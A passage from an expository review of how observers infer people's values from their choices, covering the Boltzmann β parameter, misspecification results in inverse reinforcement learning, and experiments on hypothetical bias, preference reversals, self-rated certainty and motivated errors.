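According to the first proposition, if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes, so a low β does no harm. This seems too strong, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which differs between candidate rewards. If the chosen option beats the alternative by 1 under one candidate and by 2 under another, the second gives a flawless person's choices a higher likelihood at every β above 0, even when the first is the true reward. The proposition does hold for two opposed candidates of equal size, as in the example with the flats.

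The second proposition is that a higher assumed β makes the observer more confident, as it did with the man at the lift. The proof compares two extremes. At β = 0 the observer learns nothing from a choice, and as β grows without limit, the observer rules out every reward function under which a better choice was available.

The third effect is on how an observer interprets mistakes. When a person picks an option that is worse by d, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βd), which falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the woman picks the flat without the garden by mistake, an observer who assumes β = 1.10 treats her choice as 3 to 1 evidence against her true reward. An observer who assumes β = 2.94 treats it as 19 to 1 evidence.

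In the example with the flats, overestimating how often the woman is right harms an observer's predictions more than underestimating it. We can score the predictions by the average error used earlier for the delivery game, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. When she is right 75% of the time, an observer who assumes 75% scores 0.56, while one who assumes 95% scores 0.79, which is worse than guessing. When she is right 95% of the time, an observer who assumes 75% scores 0.34, against a best possible 0.20.

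In the simulations of Ghosal and colleagues, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought inference about short-sighted people closer to what a fitted β achieved, while raising it to 5 made inference worse. They advise guessing low when no good estimate is available. However, while too low a β did little harm to the behaviour of a robot that acted on the inferred reward, it made the inferred numbers less accurate. Too low a β can also lead a system to ask for the wrong feedback. In one simulation, the default β of 1 was far too low for comparisons and too high for demonstrations, and correcting it mattered a great deal for choosing which feedback to ask for.

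Preference noise makes a calibrated β too high for people's own values, which is the more harmful error. The familiarity of everyday decisions makes it too low, as the puzzle about the drinking age suggested. An investigator who doesn't know which effect is larger has some reason to set β a little below the calibrated value.

### Small errors in the model of the person

A rationality model can have errors other than a wrong β. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases and inferred their rewards using either the correct model of the bias or a Boltzmann model with β = 10. The inferred rewards were far less accurate with the Boltzmann model. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer that she valued the nearby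 reward nearly as much as the larger one.

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it may not in tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. The assumed model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still lead to a squared error in the reward of more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who departs from the model only around the exact actions that the observer happened to record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

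Their second, more hopeful result limits the error in the inferred reward. It assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. This rules out, for example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, so improving the model lowers the limit. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that even some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

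The guarantee can also be too loose to help. For the woman choosing a flat, the divergence between 75% and 95% is about 0.23. Even if the investigator knows that the garden is worth between 0 and 1, the bound allows a squared error of about 2, although that range limits the squared error to 1. The actual squared error is 0.39.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect piloting towards the way these people flew. That is encouraging, but the unknown reward was the position of a landing pad, which the experimenters had chosen. The participants made their errors in flying the craft and did not have to decide whether they wanted to land.

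*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors leave an inferred reward usable, assuming unlimited data. It compares policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. If the Boltzmann model's only error is a wrong β, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. With any other kind of error, the ranking can be wrong. If the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies, the person may follow any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. Choices with fresh preference noise often meet that condition, but those of a woman who has permanently misjudged what a garden is worth to her may not.

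In their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Under that measure, doubling every reward can count as a huge error, even though it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as almost identical, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that, for any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann rule, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

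The proof is about the worst case, and near-indifference gives some intuition for it. A person with β = 1 chooses an option 50.02% of the time if it is better by 0.001, and 49.98% of the time if it is worse by 0.001, so a tiny change in the choice rate can reverse the inferred ranking. The reversal hardly matters if the person is almost indifferent. But a choice rate close to 50% can also come from someone who cares a great deal and whose preferences are very noisy, and for her the reversal could matter a lot.

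The same paper finds that even a very small mistake in the discount rate, which sets how much a person values later rewards, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Anyone who calibrates short-sightedness on an assigned reward and applies the result elsewhere therefore can't rely on the guarantee for a wrong β. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might reduce the danger, provided the true one remained. Later in 2024 they brought these results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and extended them to wider classes of behaviour. They still expect some error in the model to remain in all but very narrow settings, so investigators need to know how much of it they have to remove.

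## When people are unsure of their own values

A participant in a calibration study is told that a token is worth $4.50, but the woman choosing a flat has to estimate how much she values the garden. Any error in that estimate adds to the mistakes she makes in acting on it.

*Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms* (Vossler and McKee, 2006) distinguishes between forming a value for an unfamiliar good (value formation) and then reporting that value in response to a survey question (value elicitation). People who are assigned a value don't have to form one, so noise and bias parameters fitted to assigned values cover only errors in reporting.

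Errors of formation include the preference noise described in the previous section, but they can also depend on how the question is asked. The woman has little reason to think hard about gardens when she answers a survey, but good reason to when she signs a lease. If she therefore names a higher figure in surveys than she would ever pay, her answers are biased, and no value of β will correct for that.

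### Bids for tokens and for a dolphin

Economists have compared assigned values with people's own values in the same task, mostly to understand hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. The bias matters to governments that use surveys to put a price on clean rivers or wildlife. If it comes from the way people express their values, it should also appear when an experimenter assigns the values.

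Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Do people always pay less than they say?* with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose a token is worth 71 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 65, a bid of 71 wins and earns 6, while a bid of 60 loses the auction and earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is 75, a bid of 80 wins the token at a loss of 4.

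In the first experiment, 108 people in Paris and Lyon were split into groups of nine to bid for tokens. Each token had one of nine assigned resale values between 24 and 84 units of experimental money, and everyone received each value once over nine rounds. For 36 participants, profits and losses in the auction changed their pay. The other 72 received a flat €10 and knew that their profits were imaginary.

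The average bid was almost the same whether profits were real or hypothetical. Bids added up to 104.4% of the assigned values when the money was real and 105.1% when it was hypothetical. Jacquemet and colleagues fitted a regression to individual bids and estimated that hypothetical payment changed bids by about 1.4 units at an average token value of 60, an effect they could not distinguish from zero (p = 0.37).

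Bids may have been less noisy when the money was real. A group's total bid came within 10% of the assigned total in 75% of rounds with real money, compared with 53% of rounds with hypothetical money. This is weak evidence, because the rounds come from only twelve groups. If the difference holds up, unpaid calibrations like those Ghosal and colleagues ran would tend to make people look noisier than they are when something is at stake.

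In the second experiment, 36 students in Paris bid in the same type of auction to "adopt" a dolphin by donating to the conservation charity WWF. The winner would get a certificate and a photograph. Nobody told the students what this was worth. They first earned money in a general knowledge quiz, so that they would not be bidding with a gift from the experimenter. They then bid in five rounds, one of which would count. For half of them, the winner's donation came out of their earnings, while the other half knew that no donation would take place.

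| | Hypothetical payment | Real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bid | €17.43 | €2.98 |
| Median bid | €19.50 | €1.00 |
| Bids of zero | 0 of 90 | 24 of 90 |
| Bids above the bidder's earnings | 43 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The mean hypothetical and real bids differed significantly (p < 0.001), and the difference did not fade with repetition. In the fifth round, hypothetical bids averaged €18.90 and real bids averaged €2.30.

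Suppose an investigator corrects hypothetical bids by dividing them by a bias parameter, which is 1.007 when calibrated on the tokens. For the dolphin, this correction predicts an average real bid of €17.31, almost six times the actual figure. An accurate prediction for the dolphin would have required a parameter of 5.85.

### Why people bid so little for the dolphin

Jacquemet and colleagues blame poor value formation for the gap. On their account, people asked a hypothetical question do not take their budget seriously, which explains the many bids above earnings. They also think the real bids were too low, because students had come to the laboratory hoping to earn money and were put in an auction where they could only spend it. Some may have bid zero to get out of the auction.

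To test this, Jacquemet and colleagues ran a further session in which 18 students bid with real money but could decline to take part in any round without losing anything. Students declined 37 of the 90 times they could have bid, and three students declined every time. Only one bid was zero. The researchers conclude that students who bid zero in the earlier session were more likely rejecting the auction than showing that they placed no value on the dolphin.

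The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A student who does not care about adopting a dolphin would bid zero when bidding is compulsory and would probably decline when it is optional, so we would expect refusals whether or not compulsion had lowered bids. If it had, the students who still chose to bid when bidding was optional should have bid more. They bid €1.45 on average, less than the €2.98 in the compulsory auction. The groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the real bids were too low.

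The same question affects older results. Jacquemet and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that List and Shogren ran at a sports card show in Denver. Visitors first made a hypothetical bid for a baseball card and were then told that the auction was real. Between 50% and 55% of all bids dropped to zero, which accounted for over a third of the gap between hypothetical and real bids. Visitors could have bid zero in protest because they thought they had been tricked, or because they were unwilling to buy the card.

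There are other reasons to be careful when comparing the tokens with the dolphin. Each condition of the dolphin experiment had only 18 people, and the two goods differ in more than the origin of their value. The tokens let people make a profit, while the dolphin cost them money. Saying one would pay €20 for a dolphin also makes a person look kind, unlike overbidding for a token. Vossler and McKee point out that people may overstate their values for socially desirable goods when overstating costs them nothing. A student who knew the adoption was worth €3 to him could still have said €20, so his error would be in reporting his value rather than in forming it.

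The researchers also could not find out what the dolphin was really worth to anyone. They believe the true value lies somewhere between the hypothetical and real bids, but the data do not establish this. For the same reason, the experiment does not give a β for people's own values. The gap is between two average bids, and two equally noisy groups could have averages this far apart.

Murphy, Stevens and Yadav (2010), in *A Comparison of Induced Value and Home-Grown Value Experiments*, made a similar comparison with a wider range of goods and methods. According to Jacquemet and colleagues, they tested private goods, public goods, and private goods that a group votes to provide, and found hypothetical bias in every test with people's own values and in none with induced values. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to dolphins or second-price auctions.

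Results with assigned values vary somewhat. Cherry and colleagues found a hypothetical bias with them in 2004, although just four bids were responsible for it. When people use their own values, the bias differs between countries. Jacquemet and colleagues cite a study by Ehmke, Lusk and List in which people in four countries voted on buying bottled water. Participants in the United States overstated what they would pay, those in China and Niger tended to understate it, and those in France were the least prone to overstatement. An estimate of the bias based on Americans' own values would therefore have been wrong for Nigeriens, so transfer can fail between groups of people as well as between assigned and own values.

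### An assigned value that is itself uncertain

If uncertainty is what separates people's own values from assigned ones, an experimenter can try to make an assigned value uncertain too. Vossler and McKee did this with 264 students at the University of Tennessee. Each student received a card with the value of a "good", an amount of money that everyone in the group would receive if a majority voted for it. Half the cards showed an exact value, such as $4.50. The others showed a two-dollar range, such as $3.50 to $5.50, and a die roll after the vote would pick a value from that range, with every 25-cent step equally likely.

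The effect of this uncertainty depended on the type of question. When students voted yes or no at a single price, uncertainty did not significantly change how often they voted against their own interest. With real payment, 7% of those with exact values did so, compared with 12% of those with uncertain values. With hypothetical payment, 8% of each group did.

The effect was much larger when students had to answer yes or no to each of ten prices from $1 to $10. The table shows the percentage who gave at least one answer that did not maximise their expected earnings, and the percentage who gave such an answer at a price more than a dollar from the expected value.

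| Ten-price question | Any deviation | Deviation at a distant price |
|---|---|---|
| Real payment, exact value | 34% | 9% |
| Real payment, uncertain value | 72% | 21% |
| Hypothetical payment, exact value | 22% | 16% |
| Hypothetical payment, uncertain value | 53% | 30% |

The increases in the first column are statistically significant, but those in the second are not. The first column counts every vote that departs from expected value. A student whose card says $3.50 to $5.50 has an expected value of $4.50, so a no vote at $4 is counted, even though the student may simply dislike risk, which is not an error in reasoning. The second column counts only votes that are mistakes whatever the student's attitude to risk, such as a yes at $6. With about 30 students in each row, there are too few data to tell whether uncertainty made these mistakes more common.

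Part of the change in these students' behavior is probably a reasonable response to risk. A noise parameter cannot represent that response, so an investigator who fitted β to the first column would conclude that uncertainty had made the students much more careless.

The students in Tennessee were unsure of the good's value, but hypothetical payment again made no systematic difference. This is a problem for the idea that uncertainty alone causes hypothetical bias. In one version of that idea, unsure people say yes when the question is hypothetical and no when they have to pay.

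However, the uncertainty on the card is unusually simple. The student knows the range, knows that every value in it is equally likely, and knows that the average is the midpoint. Thinking longer wouldn't narrow the range. The woman choosing a flat doesn't know her range, and an afternoon in a friend's garden might change it. Vossler and McKee suggest that hypothetical questions distort answers in cases like hers, because people may spend less time forming a value, or draw on different information, when nothing depends on the answer. They cite a study by Whittington and colleagues (1992) in which people who had extra time to think before completing a survey stated lower values. If Vossler and McKee are right, even a careful calibration on uncertain tokens would miss the part of the error that comes from people not having thought about their values.

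### Lasagne and eggs

Food experiments offer another way to separate forming a value from expressing it. Researchers often measure what people will pay for food by running an auction or by offering a choice between products at stated prices. In theory, a person should reveal the same values in both. If the results differ, people may be making mistakes in the auction, or the two methods may lead them to form different values.

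Cerroni, Watson and Macdiarmid, in *Preferences for healthy and environmentally sustainable food*, tested 128 consumers in and around Aberdeen, first with tokens whose value they knew and then with frozen lasagnes. Traffic-light labels showed each lasagne's healthiness and carbon footprint. In both tasks, about half the participants bid in a second-price auction and the others made choices.

The choice method did better with the tokens, and the two methods disagreed about the lasagnes. Bidders would pay £1.13 more for a lasagne with a green carbon label than for one with a red label. The choice method gave a premium of £1.56 in the paper's model estimates and £3.12 in its comparison of the methods. The comparison's figures are all about twice the model estimates, so the exact size of the disagreement is uncertain.

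The researchers then kept only the people who had made no mistakes with the tokens. These people could express a known value correctly, so any remaining disagreement between the methods about lasagne should come from how people formed their values. Three of the four label premiums still differed significantly between methods. For the green carbon label, the auction now gave a premium of £0.47 and the choice method gave £4.29, or about half that in the model estimates.

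Only 14 bidders and 25 choosers had made no mistakes, and Cerroni and colleagues advise caution. Some results for this subgroup are strange. For example, the bidders apparently wanted a discount of £0.87 for a lasagne with an amber health label instead of a red one. The two groups also passed different tests, since bidders had to name the exact value nine times and choosers only had to pick the best of three options nine times. The successful bidders may therefore have been different kinds of people from the successful choosers. The method is clever, but the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.

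*Comparing experimental auctions and real choice experiments in food choice* by Caputo, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2023) reports a larger study in Michigan, in which 270 people bought eggs and a different 264 traded tokens. Each person used one of three auction methods or the choice method.

With tokens, choosing was again much easier than bidding. Participants picked the most profitable option in 81% of choices, while the results imply that only about 12% of bids in the second-price auction matched the token's value exactly. About 69% were within a dollar of it. For eggs, however, the two methods gave similar results. People would pay an extra $0.35 for a cage-free dozen based on the auction and $0.37 based on their choices, and the premiums for organic eggs did not differ significantly either.

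The token results would have been a poor guide to which methods agree about eggs. One possible reason is that bidding too low by the same amount for every type of egg leaves the difference between two types unchanged, so an error that looks serious with tokens can cancel out of a premium. (The method that gave higher premiums for eggs was one in which a randomly drawn price decides whether the bidder buys. It also produced the fewest exact bids for tokens, so in that case the tokens did give some warning.)

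Familiarity may explain the contrast between the two studies, but neither study varied it while holding the rest constant. People who shop for groceries have probably bought hundreds of boxes of eggs and have some idea of what cage-free is worth to them. Lasagnes in Scottish shops did not carry carbon labels, so the participants in Aberdeen had to form a value on the spot, and the method could plausibly have affected that value. Caputo and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why their results disagree with earlier work: they asked fewer questions.

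### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Preference reversals are the best-known evidence against the idea that people have settled values and make only random errors in expressing them, in which case a noise parameter might describe their choices. In experiments on these reversals, people consider pairs of gambles with roughly equal average winnings, such as a 90% chance of $4 and a 10% chance of $36. They choose one gamble from each pair and, separately, state a selling price for each gamble. Many choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

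Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, set out how to test whether noise could explain this. Their model, which Lichtenstein and Slovic introduced in 1971, assumes that a share q of people prefer the safer gamble. People make a mistake with probability r when they choose and with probability s when they state prices, and the two mistakes are independent. The share who both choose the safer gamble and price it higher is then

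a = q(1 − r)(1 − s) + (1 − q)rs

where the first term covers people who prefer the safer gamble and make no mistake, and the second covers people who prefer the riskier one and make both mistakes. Similar formulas give the share b who choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher, the share c who do the opposite, and the share d who favour the riskier gamble both times. Solving them gives

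q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

Lichtenstein and Slovic's original experiment used imaginary gambles and produced 1,038 observations, with 88, 441, 32 and 477 in the four groups. For these data, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.29, but the left-hand side, q(1 − q), cannot exceed 0.25. No combination of preferences and error rates can therefore reproduce the data.

People priced the safer gamble higher only 12% of the time, which suggests that few of them preferred it, yet they chose it 51% of the time. Their choices were related to their prices, since they chose the safer gamble 73% of the time when they had priced it higher and 48% of the time when they had not. Errors could explain the 51% if people chose more or less at random, but then their choices would be unrelated to their prices.

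*Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2003) tried to assign people an attitude to risk. The usual method is to have participants play for points that determine their chance of winning a prize, like the tickets in Harrison's experiment. Anyone who wants the prize should play it safe if the first few points add more to that chance than later ones do, and gamble if later points add more. The usual pattern of reversals disappeared, and the results were consistent with people maximising expected utility with some error ("noisy maximisation").

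Later work by the same researchers suggests that noisy maximisation can describe people with their own preferences as well as people with assigned ones, which weakens this apparent evidence against transfer. *Preference Reversals* (2010), by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that noisy maximisation also fits people with their own attitudes to risk, provided they receive real payments that reward honest answers. The 2013 paper added a condition in which participants watched the gambles being played out but earned nothing from them. Even without payment, the pattern of responses changed enough that statistical tests no longer rejected noisy maximisation.

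The table uses figures from the 2013 paper, which brings the experiments together.

| Attitude to risk and procedure | Chose the safer gamble | Priced it higher | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, imaginary gambles, 1971 | 51% | 12% | 46% |
| Own, imaginary gambles, 2013 | 67% | 40% | 41% |
| Own, played out but unpaid | 60% | 50% | 39% |
| Own, paid (earlier studies combined) | 41% | 28% | 36% |
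| Assigned risk aversion, paid | 93% | 88% | 16% |
| Assigned risk neutrality, paid | 55% | 59% | 36% |
| Assigned risk seeking, paid | 15% | 32% | 37% |

Playing out the gambles barely changed the number of reversals, but it brought choices and prices closer together. Berg and colleagues think this is because people could use the outcomes to keep score, which gave them a weak form of induced value. Seeing gambles won and lost may also have helped them work out what they wanted. Either way, much of the difference that assigned preferences had seemed to explain came from using imaginary gambles.

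Noisy maximisation fits the paid experiments as well as any model could, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds. Each experiment yields four shares that add up to 1, so only three of the numbers are independent, and the model has three parameters. It therefore fits perfectly whenever the equations have a valid solution. A perfect fit shows only that the results are not among those the model rules out.

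A model can also fit both settings with very different parameters. Solving the equations for the shares in the table gives the following error rates when people were paid.

| Attitude to risk | Errors in choosing | Errors in pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 33% | 9% |
| Assigned risk aversion | 7% | 11% |
| Assigned risk neutrality | 30% | 16% |
| Assigned risk seeking | 14% | 32% |

Someone who calibrated on assigned risk aversion and then studied people's own preferences would expect 7% of choices to be errors, while the model's estimate is 33%. But people assigned risk neutrality made errors nearly as often as people following their own preferences. The two gambles have about the same average winnings, so a risk-neutral person has little reason to prefer either and can easily choose the wrong one. Many people's own preferences may also leave them close to indifferent between these gambles.

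The Boltzmann rule can account for this, since it predicts more errors when the difference in reward is small. An investigator who knew how strongly each person preferred one gamble could perhaps use the same β throughout. The experimenter can calculate that strength for assigned preferences, but for people's own preferences it is part of what the investigator is trying to find out. Pricing errors are harder to account for, because they range from 11% to 32% among the assigned attitudes alone and do not rise and fall with choice errors.

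### Asking people how sure they are

An investigator who suspects that someone is unsure of their own values could ask them, and assume a lower β where they express doubt. This works only if people have some insight into their own uncertainty. Vossler and McKee could check this, because they had decided who was uncertain and by how much.

Students who voted yes in one of the single-price votes rated their certainty from 1 to 10. When payment was real, the average was 8.0 among students with exact values and 7.7 among those with uncertain values. When payment was hypothetical, the averages were 8.2 and 7.7. These averages barely reflect the fact that half the students did not know what the good was worth.

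The ratings were more informative about particular decisions. Students gave higher ratings when the value was further above the price. The correlation was about 0.3 among students with exact values and over 0.5 among those with uncertain ones. With real payment, students with uncertain values gave an average rating of only 5.7 when the expected value was 50 cents above the price.

Another question listed ten prices and let students answer each with a definite yes or no, or with "probably yes", "not sure" or "probably no". With real payment, when the price was 50 cents above the expected value, 66% of students with uncertain values gave one of these three hesitant answers, compared with 31% of those with exact values. But more than half the students with exact values gave a hesitant answer for at least one price. Between 10% and 20% of answers were hesitant even when the price was at least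 $2.50 away from the value, where a student with a $2 range had no reason to be unsure.

So people express doubt about a value printed on a card in front of them. Vossler and McKee think these students were unsure about the task, for instance about how their votes would count. Someone who says she is only 6 out of 10 sure about a garden may be unsure what it is worth to her, or she may have found the question confusing, and her rating doesn't show which. A β calibrated on assigned values would miss only doubt about the garden's worth.

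Asking about certainty may also change the answers. When students knew that a certainty question would follow, 13% voted against their interest, compared with 9% without it. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.096) and came mainly from students with uncertain values. Vossler and McKee suspect that students were more willing to vote yes when the good was probably not worth the price because they could then say they were unsure.

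Researchers have nevertheless used this type of rating to correct hypothetical surveys, and Vossler and McKee report that the corrected figures sometimes come close to what people actually pay. They also quote Murphy and Stevens, who warn that such corrections should be used cautiously until someone understands why they work. A correction that closes the gap between stated and actual payments for one good could be compensating for boasting, haste or real doubt, and the proportions of these may differ for the next good.

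## When people have a stake in the conclusion

Someone who is unsure what adopting a dolphin is worth to her may bid too much or too little. Motivated reasoning biases her towards a conclusion she would like to be true, such as that she is generous, and the size of the bias depends on how much she wants that conclusion to be true.

As a rough model, let the strength of the bias be

b = k × m

where m is how much a person wants to believe something, or to be excused for something, and k is how easily such wishes sway her. Someone steering a marker across coloured tiles has no reason to wish that red tiles were worth more than the screen says. For her m = 0, so b = 0 whatever her k is. An investigator who fits b on this task will correctly find that it is about zero, and more data from the same task will only make the investigator surer. None of it helps to predict how she will reason about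 whether she drinks too much. The optimism in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations is easier to calibrate, because any tile that is worth points gives optimism something to act on.

Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, describe a person's identity as a set of beliefs about their core traits, values, goals and social ties. They conclude from a review of the economic literature that the wish to protect these beliefs changes how people process information and what they choose. Because some of these beliefs are about values, a person often has a stake in the question that reward inference is meant to answer. The parameters k and m are also unlikely to be constants, because the tendency to reason this way varies with the person and the situation (Fiedler et al., 2023).

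### Adding nothing to a donation

Experiments on giving provide the clearest evidence that a bias can appear only when it is useful. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2019) offered 198 people online a series of choices between money for the Make-A-Wish Foundation and money for themselves. The charity's payment appeared as four or five separate amounts, such as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents, and participants had to click to uncover most of them. Some of the payments came in two versions, identical except that one ended with an extra "+ 0".

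The researchers had first asked each person how much money for themselves they would value as much as 150 cents for the charity. They used that sum as the person's alternative in every choice, so many of the choices were close. They picked one choice at random and carried it out.

People chose the charity's payment 58% of the time when it had four amounts. Adding a zero lowered this rate by 6 percentage points, although the charity would have received the same money. Adding a fifth real amount, which raised the donation by a third on average, increased the rate by 11 points. The decrease from adding a zero was therefore more than half the size of the increase from adding a real amount.

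Bad arithmetic doesn't explain the effect. A separate group of 100 people, paid to add up the amounts, got 98% of the sums right without the extra zero and 99% right with it. The zero also made no significant difference to the choices of another 199 participants, who had nothing to gain from it because they were choosing between the same payments and a fixed 150 cents for the same charity.

In another version, 202 people chose between a sum of several amounts and a fixed 150 cents, with both options paying themselves. The zero again made no difference. This version comes close to an induced value in Smith's sense. The version with two donations resembles an assigned reward, because everyone who wanted the charity to have more money faced the same right answer, but nobody told participants to value the charity or paid them for picking the larger donation. Exley and Kessler treat the two-donation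 version as the proper control, because a fixed 150 cents for oneself is a higher stake than most people faced in the main version. An investigator who calibrated a model on either version would have given the zero no effect, and the model would have been wrong about choices between the charity and oneself.

A slight dislike of zeros could also explain this result without any selfish motive. It would not change a choice between 165 cents and 150 cents for the same charity, because anyone can see which is larger, but it might sway someone torn between a donation and money for herself. In a later test, Exley and Kessler had 200 people choose between payments to two different charities, a comparison that also has no obvious right answer. An irrelevant zero lowered the share choosing the payment that contained it by only 1 percentage point, which makes a selfish motive the more likely cause.

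### Other excuses

Two other experiments used different kinds of irrelevant information. In the salience experiment, each amount went to a different state chapter of the charity, and some lists also named a chapter that would receive nothing, although participants already knew that unlisted chapters would receive nothing. In the anchoring experiment, people made a single choice about a 200-cent donation, which the researchers either stated directly or described in a roundabout way. The table gives the share of people who chose the donation when the irrelevant information was absent, followed by the change in percentage points when it was present.

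| Irrelevant information | Alternative was money for oneself | Alternative was money for charity |
|---|---|---|
| A zero added to the sum | 58%, −6* | 62%, +1 |
| Naming a chapter that gets nothing | 42%, −9* | 58%, −4* |
| "The smaller of 400 cents and 200 cents" | 80%, −11* | 93%, 0 |
| "400 − 200 cents" | 80%, −10* | 93%, +1 |
| "50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 0 cents" | 80%, −20* | 93%, −5 |

\* p < 0.05

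In the salience experiment, people made the error even without a selfish motive, and having one roughly doubled it. A bias parameter calibrated on choices between donations would have had the right sign there but been too small.

The difference between choices made with and without a personal stake can also overstate how much the stake changes people's reasoning. Exley and Kessler ran another experiment on correlation neglect, the failure to allow for overlap between pieces of information. When they described a 200-cent donation in a way that invited this error, the share choosing it fell from 93% to 25% if the alternative was a smaller donation, but only from 79% to 49% if the alternative was money for oneself. The second fall could be smaller even if selfishness did not make people more careful. If both groups misread the donation as about 120 cents, nearly everyone comparing it with 150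 cents for the same charity would reject it, while many of those comparing it with money for themselves would face a close choice.

These figures come from the 2019 working paper, and the project changed before publication. In the 2022 version, which covers 5,432 people, Exley and Kessler conclude that selfish motives can worsen or reduce errors from correlation neglect and anchoring. The abstract of the 2024 version in the *American Economic Review* keeps the central claim that people use the possibility of an honest mistake to justify what they do. It describes correlation neglect and anchoring as the more complex cases and does not mention salience. The evidence is therefore strongest for the simple sums, where people hardly ever err without a motive.

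Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every published result from the original data and code. They found that some essential data on individual participants were missing, which prevented thorough robustness checks. This rules out slips in the calculations, but the reproduction involved no new participants.

### Why the usual remedies failed

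If confusion were the cause, practice and clearer information should help. Exley and Kessler tried several remedies on the experiment with the extra zero.

Practice did not reduce the effect. Each person made 48 choices, and the effect was, if anything, larger in the later ones. It also persisted when people looked at every amount. In one version, people could leave most of the amounts covered, but they uncovered all of them in 44% of their choices. In those choices, the zero still lowered the share choosing the charity by 11 percentage points.

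Showing the total on the screen reduced the effect to 3 points. In the last version, participants had to type in the correct total before each choice, and the effect was 2 points and no longer significant. Exley and Kessler describe this as eliminating the errors. That may be right, but 2 points is not much less than 3, and only 168 people took part in this version.

That these remedies failed matters for calibration because investigators use similar ones, such as practice rounds and comprehension tests, to reduce noise. Someone who passes every test on an assigned reward could still make the error when it supports a conclusion she wants.

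Excuses can also make a model attribute a choice to the wrong value. Exley and Kessler cite an experiment by Snyder and colleagues (1979) in which people decided whether to watch a film alongside someone with a disability. They avoided that person more often when they could pass the avoidance off as a preference for a different film. A reward model fitted to those choices would give a wrong estimate of their taste in films. Exley and Kessler also cite studies in which people used their attitudes to risk as a similar excuse, so someone who turns down a risky donation may look more risk-averse than she is with her own money.

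### Good news and bad news about oneself

People can have a stake in what they believe. This matters for reward inference because choices depend on beliefs as well as values. A man who turns down a demanding job may dislike the work, or he may think he would fail at it.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether she is in the top half of a group. She starts at even odds and receives signals that are right two-thirds of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a good signal doubles the odds and a bad one halves them, so equal numbers of each should leave her at 50%. But suppose she gives bad signals only half their proper weight, so that each divides the odds by 1.41 instead of 2. After one good and one bad signal, she is 59% sure that she is in the top half, and after ten of each she is 97% sure. If she weighs signals about coloured balls correctly, a model calibrated on those judgments would predict 50%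 in both cases.

Experimental results differ on how common this asymmetry is. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback about their intelligence and their looks. People followed Bayes' theorem fairly closely when the news was good, but took less account of the strength of the evidence when the news was bad. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, studied outcomes that affected only people's earnings and found no asymmetry, which fits the idea that the asymmetry depends on a threat to self-image.

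*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2019) is harder to reconcile with this. Coutts compared events that reflected on the person, events that only affected their earnings and events that did neither. People departed from Bayes' theorem in much the same way for all three, and he cautioned against attributing the departures to motives. His results suggest that a parameter calibrated on neutral events would have transferred reasonably well to events in which people had a stake.

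*Motivated mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2024) may explain part of the disagreement. Participants received signals about their own performance on an IQ test, or about something that did not reflect on them. When two signals were identical, the second could be a repeat of the first. Participants generally underestimated how likely a repeat was. They did so more when the signals were flattering, but this difference vanished when the signals did not reflect on them. The difference was only about 4 percentage points, and Bolte and Fan found no significant asymmetry in what participants came to believe about their test results. Motivated reasoning could thus affect one step of someone's thinking without visibly changing their conclusion.

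Whether people expect to learn the truth may also affect how they update their beliefs. *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (Batmanov and Grigoryeva, 2023) re-examined an experiment by Drobner (2022) on beliefs about performance in an IQ test. In Drobner's preferred analysis, people gave more weight to good news than to bad only when they did not expect to find out how they had done. If this holds more widely, models calibrated on assigned rewards may underestimate the bias, because those experiments usually show people their score. A man who believes he turned down a promotion for his family may never have that belief tested.

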